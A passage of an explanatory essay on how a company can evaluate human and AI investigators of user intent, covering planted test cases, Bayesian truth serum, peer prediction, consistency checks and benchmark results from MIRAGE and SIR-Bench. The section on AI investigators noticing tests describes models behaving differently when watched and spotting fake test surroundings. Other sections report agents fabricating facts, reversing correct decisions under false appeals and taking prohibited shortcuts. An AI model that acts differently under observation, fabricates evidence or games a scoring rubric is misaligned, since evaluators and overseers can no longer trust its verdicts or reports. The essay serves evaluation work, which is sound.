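Adding a different kind of judge does more than adding another similar one. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding weaker judges to gain independence isn't always worthwhile. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For investigations of users, the company may have to create those cases itself.

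### Planted cases

A planted case has a known answer, and the company mixes it in with real ones. If an investigator gets 45 of 50 right, the estimated accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. With 180 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. The company also needs enough cases of each kind. If only 10 of the 50 involve intruders and the investigator catches 9, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

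Planted cases can also show how many of the verdicts on real accounts are likely to be right. Suppose investigators flag 90% of planted intruders and 10% of planted harmless users, and flag 12% of real accounts. If *x* is the share of real accounts that belong to intruders,

$$0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.12,$$

so *x* is 2.5%. Only about 19% of the flags on real accounts would then be correct, even though the investigators were right on 90% of the planted cases of either kind. The estimate is fragile, however. If investigators actually flag 12% of harmless users, there may be no intruders at all. It also assumes that they treat planted and real cases alike, which they may not if the planted ones are easy to recognise.

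### Can investigators spot the test?

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's forensic laboratory makes its mock cases look real. Staff outside the testing sections invent a suspect, choose a real street address, get a genuine police case number and submit the request under a real officer's name. For fingerprint cases, employees put their own prints into the local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 mock samples, and analysts recognized 51 of them (5%) as tests. That count excludes any samples that analysts suspected were tests but didn't report.

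The disguise matters. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

*Blind testing in firearms* reports no false identifications or eliminations in 529 comparisons from planted cases with a definite right answer. But examiners answered "inconclusive" on 31% of comparisons when the evidence came from the same gun and 74% when it came from different guns. Only 37 of the 143 comparisons between different guns got a definite answer, so the absence of errors in that group is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult, and the laboratory counts a justified "inconclusive" as satisfactory.

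AI investigators may also notice when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that notices might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the models act on it.

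*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two reasons an agent may suspect a test: the task seems like one, or the surroundings look fake. Suspicion about the task does little harm to the evaluation if the same task causes it in real work. An agent that suspects a test whenever someone asks for a bank's login page will do so with real users too. Fake surroundings are worse because only the planted cases have them. An account created yesterday, with no payment history and no ordinary conversations, would make a planted case easy to spot.

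The company can compare how often its agent mentions being tested when it works on planted cases and when it works on real ones, as the developers of a model called Beam did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The company could also ask another model to identify the planted cases in a mixed set. If that model does much better than chance, the planted cases need to look more like real ones.

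### Does staged intent resemble real intent?

Houston's laboratory knows which gun fired a bullet because its own staff fired it. Intent is harder to stage. A company can pay someone to play an intruder, but the actor doesn't want to rob the bank and has no reason to fear getting caught. The actor may also be less patient than a criminal who expects to make money. And if the company writes the script, the case will contain only tricks the company already knows.

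Giving the actor a goal instead of a script helps with the last problem. For harmless cases, the company can recruit real testers, with their clients' permission, and let them do their ordinary work. It can also reuse old cases in which a confession or a court established the facts, after removing anything discovered later. However, these cases over-represent intruders who were easy to catch. Replaying recorded attacks, as SIR-Bench does, makes the actions realistic, but it establishes what happened more firmly than why it happened.

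Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to checking an instrument's calibration. Passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field, but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. Results from planted cases about intent should be interpreted the same way. Missing half of the staged intruders is a serious problem, but an investigator who catches them all may still miss real ones.

### Bayesian truth serum

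A company can also score investigators against one another on real cases. The simplest way is to reward agreement with the majority, but this penalizes anyone who notices something colleagues missed. The psychologist Dražen Prelec designed the "Bayesian truth serum" to avoid that problem by having each person give a verdict and predict how everyone else will answer.

Suppose 60% of a large group of investigators say "tester" and 40% say "intruder". On average (the method uses a geometric average), they had predicted 80% and 20%. Each verdict earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

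$$\text{tester: }\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}=-0.29,\qquad \text{intruder: }\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}=0.69.$$

The investigators who said "intruder" score higher although they were in the minority, because their answer was more common than the group expected.

Each investigator also gets a score for the prediction, which is zero if it was exactly right and negative otherwise. For someone who predicted 80% and 20%, it is

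$$0.6\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.4\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}=-0.10.$$

Investigators benefit from answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An investigator who sees signs of an intruder will expect more colleagues to see them, and so to answer "intruder", than the group as a whole predicts. This argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

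The same idea can be used to choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg but saw why others would choose Philadelphia. "No" was therefore more popular than people predicted. Across 490 questions, including diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than choosing the most popular one.

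The method needs some people in the group to be better informed than the rest. If nearly all the investigators wrongly believe that testers never work at weekends, 90% might call a weekend user an intruder after predicting that 85% would. "Intruder" is then surprisingly popular, so it earns a small positive score, while the few who correctly said "tester" score −0.41. The scoring rewards the mistake even though everyone answered honestly. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

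### Peer prediction and reciprocal scoring

Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied to language models, a separate model predicts one participant's answer, reads another participant's answer, and predicts again. The answer it read earns

$$\ln P(\text{other answer}\mid\text{this answer})-\ln P(\text{other answer}).$$

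If reading an investigator's report raises the predicted chance that a colleague will say "intruder" from 30% to 60%, and the colleague does say it, the report scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A vague report would hardly change the prediction, so it would score close to zero.

The predicting model can be less capable than the participants. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor, whereas ordinary model graders did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. That is encouraging for catching lies, but peer prediction doesn't help with the weekend fallacy, because a report based on a common misconception predicts colleagues' verdicts very well.

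Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate, highly skilled group, on the theory that the best way to do this is to work out the right answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested it with 1,284 people who forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win a prize for accuracy and others for matching "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A control group had no such incentive. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a secondary measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

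This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. But the participants knew the panel was skilled, and the panel had earned that reputation on questions with known answers. Nobody has a comparable record of judging strangers' intent, unless planted cases have provided one.

Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method can fail. Participants might settle on a lazy answer that they expect others to give, or secretly coordinate with friends on the panel. They also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the panel won't find. If each panel member has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 members of a large panel miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But a company is more likely to use a panel of three, and all three would miss it 73% of the time. An investigator who had the excellent idea of comparing the user's scripts with the bank's published list of systems could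 then lose points for it.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some errors are visible in a single investigator's answers. Suppose an investigator gives a 71% chance that the user is a tester, 6% that they are a student and 40% that they are an intruder. These add up to 117%. If the investigator bought a ticket on each explanation for 71, 6 and 40 cents, and the ticket for the true explanation paid $1, the investigator would spend $1.17 and lose 17 cents whoever the user was.

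*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. For example, if an investigator estimates a 24% chance that the user is an intruder and a 50% chance that an intruder would attack this bank, the chance of both must be 12%. If the investigator says 20%, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

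Verdicts should also stay the same when irrelevant details change. The company can give an AI agent the same file with a different username, a different bank or the linked accounts listed in another order. If the agent's probability of an intruder jumps from 24% to 50%, at least one figure is wrong. Human investigators will remember the file, so to test them the company has to change more of it or wait several months.

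An investigator could pass all these tests by giving the same three probabilities for every account. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index therefore divides discrimination (how much the answers differ between cases) by inconsistency (how much they differ when the investigator reviews the same case again). Here are two investigators' estimates of the chance of an intruder, with each account reviewed twice.

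| | Account A | Account B | Account C | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator | 8%, 12% | 38%, 42% | 68%, 72% | 225 |
| Second investigator | 20%, 40% | 30%, 50% | 40%, 60% | 1 |

For the first investigator, the averages are 10, 40 and 70, with a variance of 900. Each average comes from two estimates, so doubling the variance gives 1,800 for discrimination. The variance within each pair is 8, so the score is 1,800/8, or 225. The second investigator's score of 1 is about what random guessing would produce.

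A very low CWS score is a good reason to distrust an investigator, but a high score is only weak evidence that their answers are right. An investigator who judged accounts by the length of the username would score highly, because their judgements would be perfectly consistent and would discriminate sharply between accounts. Scores have also failed to reflect expertise where one would expect them to. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the score.

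### Turning intent into checkable predictions

Nobody may ever learn what the user in the running example intended, but the company can see what the user does next. The investigator can therefore state what each explanation implies about later behaviour. To calculate the probability of an event, the investigator multiplies the probability of each of the three explanations by the probability of the event if that explanation is true, then adds the three results.

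The table gives invented probabilities for three events in the next 30 days. The last two columns compare the investigator who puts the chance of an intruder at 24% with a colleague who puts it at 70% and splits the remaining 30% between tester and student in the same ratio as the investigator.

| Event | If tester | If student | If intruder | Prediction at 24% | Prediction at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
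| Asks for help writing up findings for a client | 50% | 20% | 5% | 38% | 18% |
| Asks how to hide from the bank's fraud team | 2% | 2% | 40% | 11% | 29% |
| Asks for a second bank's login page | 10% | 5% | 50% | 19% | 38% |

The investigator's prediction for the second bank's page is 0.71 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.50, or 19%. After 30 days, the company can calculate a Brier score for each prediction. One account is weak evidence, but across 100 similar accounts the two investigators would expect about 19 and 38 such requests, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

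Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 separate questions, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, written by a participant in a large forecasting tournament. Three predictions about one user aren't separate questions, because an intruder will probably make several of them come out the same way.

Before the 30 days begin, the company must settle the wording, the deadline and who will check the result. Wording such as "The user behaves suspiciously" would only restart the argument about intent. The account also has to stay open, since a banned user can't ask for anything. This limits the method to cases where waiting is safe, perhaps with the service refusing dangerous requests in the meantime. If the company keeps open only the accounts that look harmless, the results won't apply to the rest, so it should choose at random among those it can safely leave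 open.

A prediction can fail even if the verdict was right. If 38 of the 100 users ask for a second bank's page, there may be more intruders than the first investigator thought, or more than 10% of testers may have several banks as clients. Planting real testers among the accounts would help distinguish these explanations, because the company could count how many of them ask for a second page.

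## Does a better process lead to more correct conclusions?

A company that grades its investigators' reasoning usually hopes that those with better grades also reach correct verdicts more often. It can't check this on ordinary cases because it doesn't know which verdicts were correct. The evidence has to come from cases with known answers, such as forecasts that can now be checked against what happened and test cases that researchers built.

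### An untested bet

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, are sceptical of what they call US intelligence agencies' "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the agencies' standards will be more accurate. If the agencies are right, analysts whose supervisors praise their reasoning should prove accurate more often. Tetlock and Mellers see no guarantee of this, partly because supervisors may give better ratings to analysts they agree with. They proposed comparing the ratings with later accuracy, which would have required the agencies to start recording accuracy.

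Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011) gives arguments for and against grading analysts on their process. Critics worry that rules become rituals, and that analysts spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour instead of understanding the world. Defenders reply that it is unfair to blame analysts for events nobody could have foreseen, and that people can also game accuracy scores, for example by making more easy predictions.

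People can also value sound reasoning for its own sake. A colleague can find and correct a mistake in a report that includes the reasoning behind it, and a user who appeals a ban deserves a reason that somebody can examine.

Some steps are also bound to improve accuracy on average if the investigator carries them out properly. Asking the bank about the login-page user, for example, has a 57% chance of cutting the probability of an intruder to about 0.4% and a 43% chance of raising it to 54%. The expected Brier score, on which lower is better, is then

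$$0.57\times0.004\times0.996+0.43\times0.54\times0.46\approx0.11,$$

compared with 0.18 without asking. Nobody needs an experiment to establish that, given those probabilities. But real investigators may misread the answer, update too little or never think of asking, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### How accurate are real intelligence forecasts?

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Unusually, internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a numerical probability. Outside experts determined what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

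Easy questions could explain some of this success, although the analysts also did well on questions that experts rated harder. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good accuracy and no sign that easy topics were the main reason.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes changed every 75% to 90%, every 25% to 10%, and adjusted the other probabilities similarly, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A grader reading one report would have had no reason to object to a 75% estimate in it, and might have praised the caution.

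Mandel and Barnes didn't grade the reasoning, so their results can't show whether better-argued forecasts were more accurate. Researchers in the United States came slightly closer to testing this by using 41 reports that already had a reputation for quality. They drew 99 questions from the reports and asked five experienced analysts for their own forecasts, then for the probability that each report implied. The analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the report, had an average Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the forecasts they took from the reports.

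Some of this error probably came from the readers rather than the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Even a thorough, well-sourced report can leave its readers unsure what it predicts.

Forecasting tournaments offer better evidence that some working habits are associated with accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Accurate forecasters tended to deliberate longer and update their forecasts more often. Forecasters also did better if they had training in probability or a team to discuss their reasons with. A company could log most of this. But the most able or motivated people may also deliberate longest, so making everyone deliberate longer might not improve accuracy much.

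### Should people answer for their process or their results?

Earlier laboratory experiments mostly favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their results. People who had to answer for results were more likely to persist with failing decisions and less likely to think in complex ways. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks for which the researchers already knew the best procedure.

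A much longer experiment, run during a forecasting tournament in 2014 and 2015, produced the opposite result. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers trained everyone in the same guidelines, then held each person accountable for their accuracy, their process or both, assigned at random.

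Half of the process score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from ratings of those explanations by other trained forecasters, who couldn't see the writer's name or probability. The table gives the accuracy of each group's average forecast. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used above.

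| What participants answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The accuracy group's advantage grew over the ten months. For individual forecasters, the advantage was smaller and statistically significant on only one of two measures. The accuracy group also got a score whenever a question closed, while the process group got a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only at the end of the season. The accuracy group may therefore have done better because it had more chances to learn from its mistakes.

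The published example of a feedback letter to the process group says that the group's accuracy would be judged. If participants received that version, the groups differed less clearly than the researchers intended.

A company that can't score accuracy needs to know whether grading the process is better than grading nothing. People who weren't accountable for anything scored 0.41, much worse than the process group. But they had no training and were recruited separately, so the comparison is weak.

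In the same experiment, forecasters whose explanations got higher ratings also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. If both measures follow bell curves, the person with the better-rated explanations would be the more accurate of two randomly chosen forecasters about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That difference is too small for a company to choose between two investigators on ratings alone.

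Raters probably rewarded presentation in part. Longer explanations scored higher, and the process group's advantage in ratings largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for length and the number of guidelines people said they had used. Answering for their process did make people more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of views of the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. But each change improved the reader's accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

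Results vary from task to task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that accountability generally didn't improve judgements in tasks where chance played a large part or the subject was politically charged, and sometimes made them worse. Judging a stranger's intent may well resemble those tasks.

### MIRAGE and the evidence on another page

AI agents' traces show which evidence they found, so researchers can study the link between process and verdict more closely. Sakib and colleagues created MIRAGE, a set of 750 tasks in which an agent moderates a forum, investigates possible fraud at an online shop or reviews a Wikipedia edit. The information the agent sees first often points to the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is on another page, such as a user's history.

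The published results cover 115 of the tasks and eight models: Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, three sizes of Qwen-3, Mistral Large and Mistral Small 4. Stronger models now exist, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the scores changed when the researchers gave the agents hints about where to look.

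| Domain | Required pages visited | Reasoning score | Decision score | Hints: pages visited | Hints: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 30% | 37% | 54% | +3 | 0 |
| Online shop | 38% | 31% | 41% | +16 | +11 |
| Forum | 49% | 26% | 65% | +9 | +8 |

The agents made their best decisions on the forum tasks, where their reasoning was worst. Sakib and colleagues report that the decision score exceeded the reasoning score in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, although their results table shows 21.

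An agent can guess a decision much more easily than it can guess the facts behind it, so this comparison is less damning than it sounds. Suppose an agent can approve an order, deny it or pass it to a person, and the right choice is to deny it. MIRAGE gives 1 point for denying, 0.8 for passing it on and 0 for approving, so an agent that chose at random would average 0.6, while its reasoning score could be close to zero.

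Across the eight models, the correlation between reasoning score and decision score is about −0.4 for Wikipedia, −0.2 for the shop and 0.4 for the forum. With so few models, all three results are compatible with no link between reasoning well and deciding correctly. The model that graded the reasoning also knew the correct decision, which should have made any link look stronger than it was.

Agents can make the right decision without finding the evidence for it. On forum tasks that required checking a claim against images and other sources, they scored 64% for decisions but 1.5% for reasoning. They worked from text alone, so they may have been unable to examine some of the evidence. They did worst on Wikipedia edits by several accounts working together, scoring 10% for decisions, because the pattern is not visible on any single page.

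Fabricated facts appeared in 12.6% of all 2,424 runs. Without hints, the rate ranged from 6% to 32% depending on the model and domain. Software counted a fact as fabricated when it found no matching text in the answer key or the pages the agent had visited, so it may have counted some paraphrases as fabrications.

The hints come closest to a test of cause and effect, because they changed how the agents searched. Better searching was followed by better decisions in the shop and on the forum, but not on Wikipedia, where five of the eight models made worse decisions with hints. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the agents found the contradictory evidence but still kept a plausible first impression. The published figures use the better of two kinds of hint for each result, which probably exaggerates the gains.

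A decision can also change after a good investigation. When a user sent a false appeal against a correct decision, the GPT model reversed the decision 60% of the time and a Gemini model 52%. A process score for the original investigation would not reveal this weakness.

### What did SIR-Bench's agent find for itself?

A security agent can get many alerts right by repeating the alert's contents. To detect this, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scored an agent on how much new evidence it found as well as on its verdict. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, took 129 patterns from real incidents and replayed variations of them in test accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Engineers listed what a thorough investigation of each should find.

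| Type of alert | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | New findings recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated login attempts | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Reported overall | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

The overall figures in the last two columns don't match the rows above them. Weighting the rows by number of cases gives an overall rate of about 69% for false alarms rejected and about 34% for new findings recovered. The overall detection rate is consistent with its rows.

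The agent detected nearly all the malicious-file attacks but recovered less than a fifth of the new findings. It also wrongly treated more than half of the harmless malicious-file alerts as attacks. It may have assumed the worst when it found little, which produces a correct verdict whenever there is an attack. The low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed to search thoroughly, because the logs available to it contained little about what happened inside a machine.

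The agent's detection rate was above the 85–90% that Begimher and colleagues give for human analysts, and its rejection rate was within or just below the human range of 70–80%. The human figures come from everyday operations, not the same 794 cases. The agent's accusations would also be less reliable where attacks are rarer. If only 10% of accounts belonged to intruders, an agent with a detection rate of 97.1% and a rejection rate of 73.4% would be right in only about 29% of its accusations.

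Begimher and colleagues also use a model as a judge. Its default finding is that no attack took place, and the agent must supply concrete evidence to change that. This default is sensible when the agent accuses a user. But an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating it already matches the default, so a company should also require evidence for clearing a user.

### Why the link can be weak

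A careless investigator choosing between two explanations will often pick the right one by luck, which weakens the link between a better process and correct conclusions. Some correct verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench came from investigations that took prohibited shortcuts.

When most cases are easy, the benefit of care can look small. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, and that careful and careless investigators are both right on 95% of them. On the hard cases, careful investigators are right 70% of the time and careless ones 50%. Overall accuracy is then 90% for careful investigators and 86% for careless ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the correlation between care and being right in a given case is only about 0.06. But care prevents 40% of the mistakes on hard cases, where a company most needs help.

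A rubric can also measure the wrong steps. Begimher and colleagues found that their agent always used every tool an investigation called for. A rubric based on tool use would have given it full marks even on the 14 attacks it missed and the 85 false alarms it accepted. A rubric that rewarded using ACH would have the same problem, because the technique made analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate.

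### A study that would settle it

A company could measure the link between process and correctness with planted cases. Most should be hard, and the first impression should be right in some and wrong in others, so that investigators can't do well by always trusting it or always doubting it. Using hard cases also greatly reduces the number needed. In the example above, reliably detecting the difference between 86% and 90% would take about 1,000 cases for each kind of investigator, while detecting the difference between 50% and 70% would take only about 90.

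To test whether better reasoning leads to more correct verdicts, a company should compare several investigators on each case. Otherwise, an easy case could produce both a neat argument and a correct verdict, and the company would wrongly credit the reasoning for the verdict. With AI agents, the company can run the same agent on the same file many times and compare the runs that included a certain check with those that didn't.

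The graders should score the frozen files before anyone tells them the truth, and there should be enough graders to make the scores reliable. Noise in either measure reduces the correlation between process and accuracy:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_P\,R_A}.$$

Here $R_P$ is the reliability of the process scores and $R_A$ the reliability of the accuracy scores. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and $R_A$ is 0.5 because each investigator has worked on few cases. With a single grader whose reliability is 0.37, as in the Melbourne experiment, the observed correlation would be only 0.26. Seven such graders would raise it to about 0.38, and more cases per investigator would raise it further. The correlation of 0.27 in the forecasting tournament may therefore understate the true correlation.

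The company should compare each rubric item with accuracy separately, choose the weights using half of the cases, and test them on the other half. It should also repeat the study for different kinds of investigation. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the method that works best for common events may not work best for rare ones, so the best method for investigating routine fraud may also differ from the best one for a planned attack.

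Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that a step helps, since better investigators may be more likely to take it. To find out, the company could, for example, require a random half of its investigators to contact the bank and let the others decide whether to.

Finally, it should repeat the comparison after the investigators have worked under the rubric for several months. In all three tournament groups, participants who used the guidelines more were more accurate, but the group held accountable only for its process was still the least accurate. A rubric that predicts accuracy when investigators don't know about it may predict less once their pay, or an agent's training, depends on the score.
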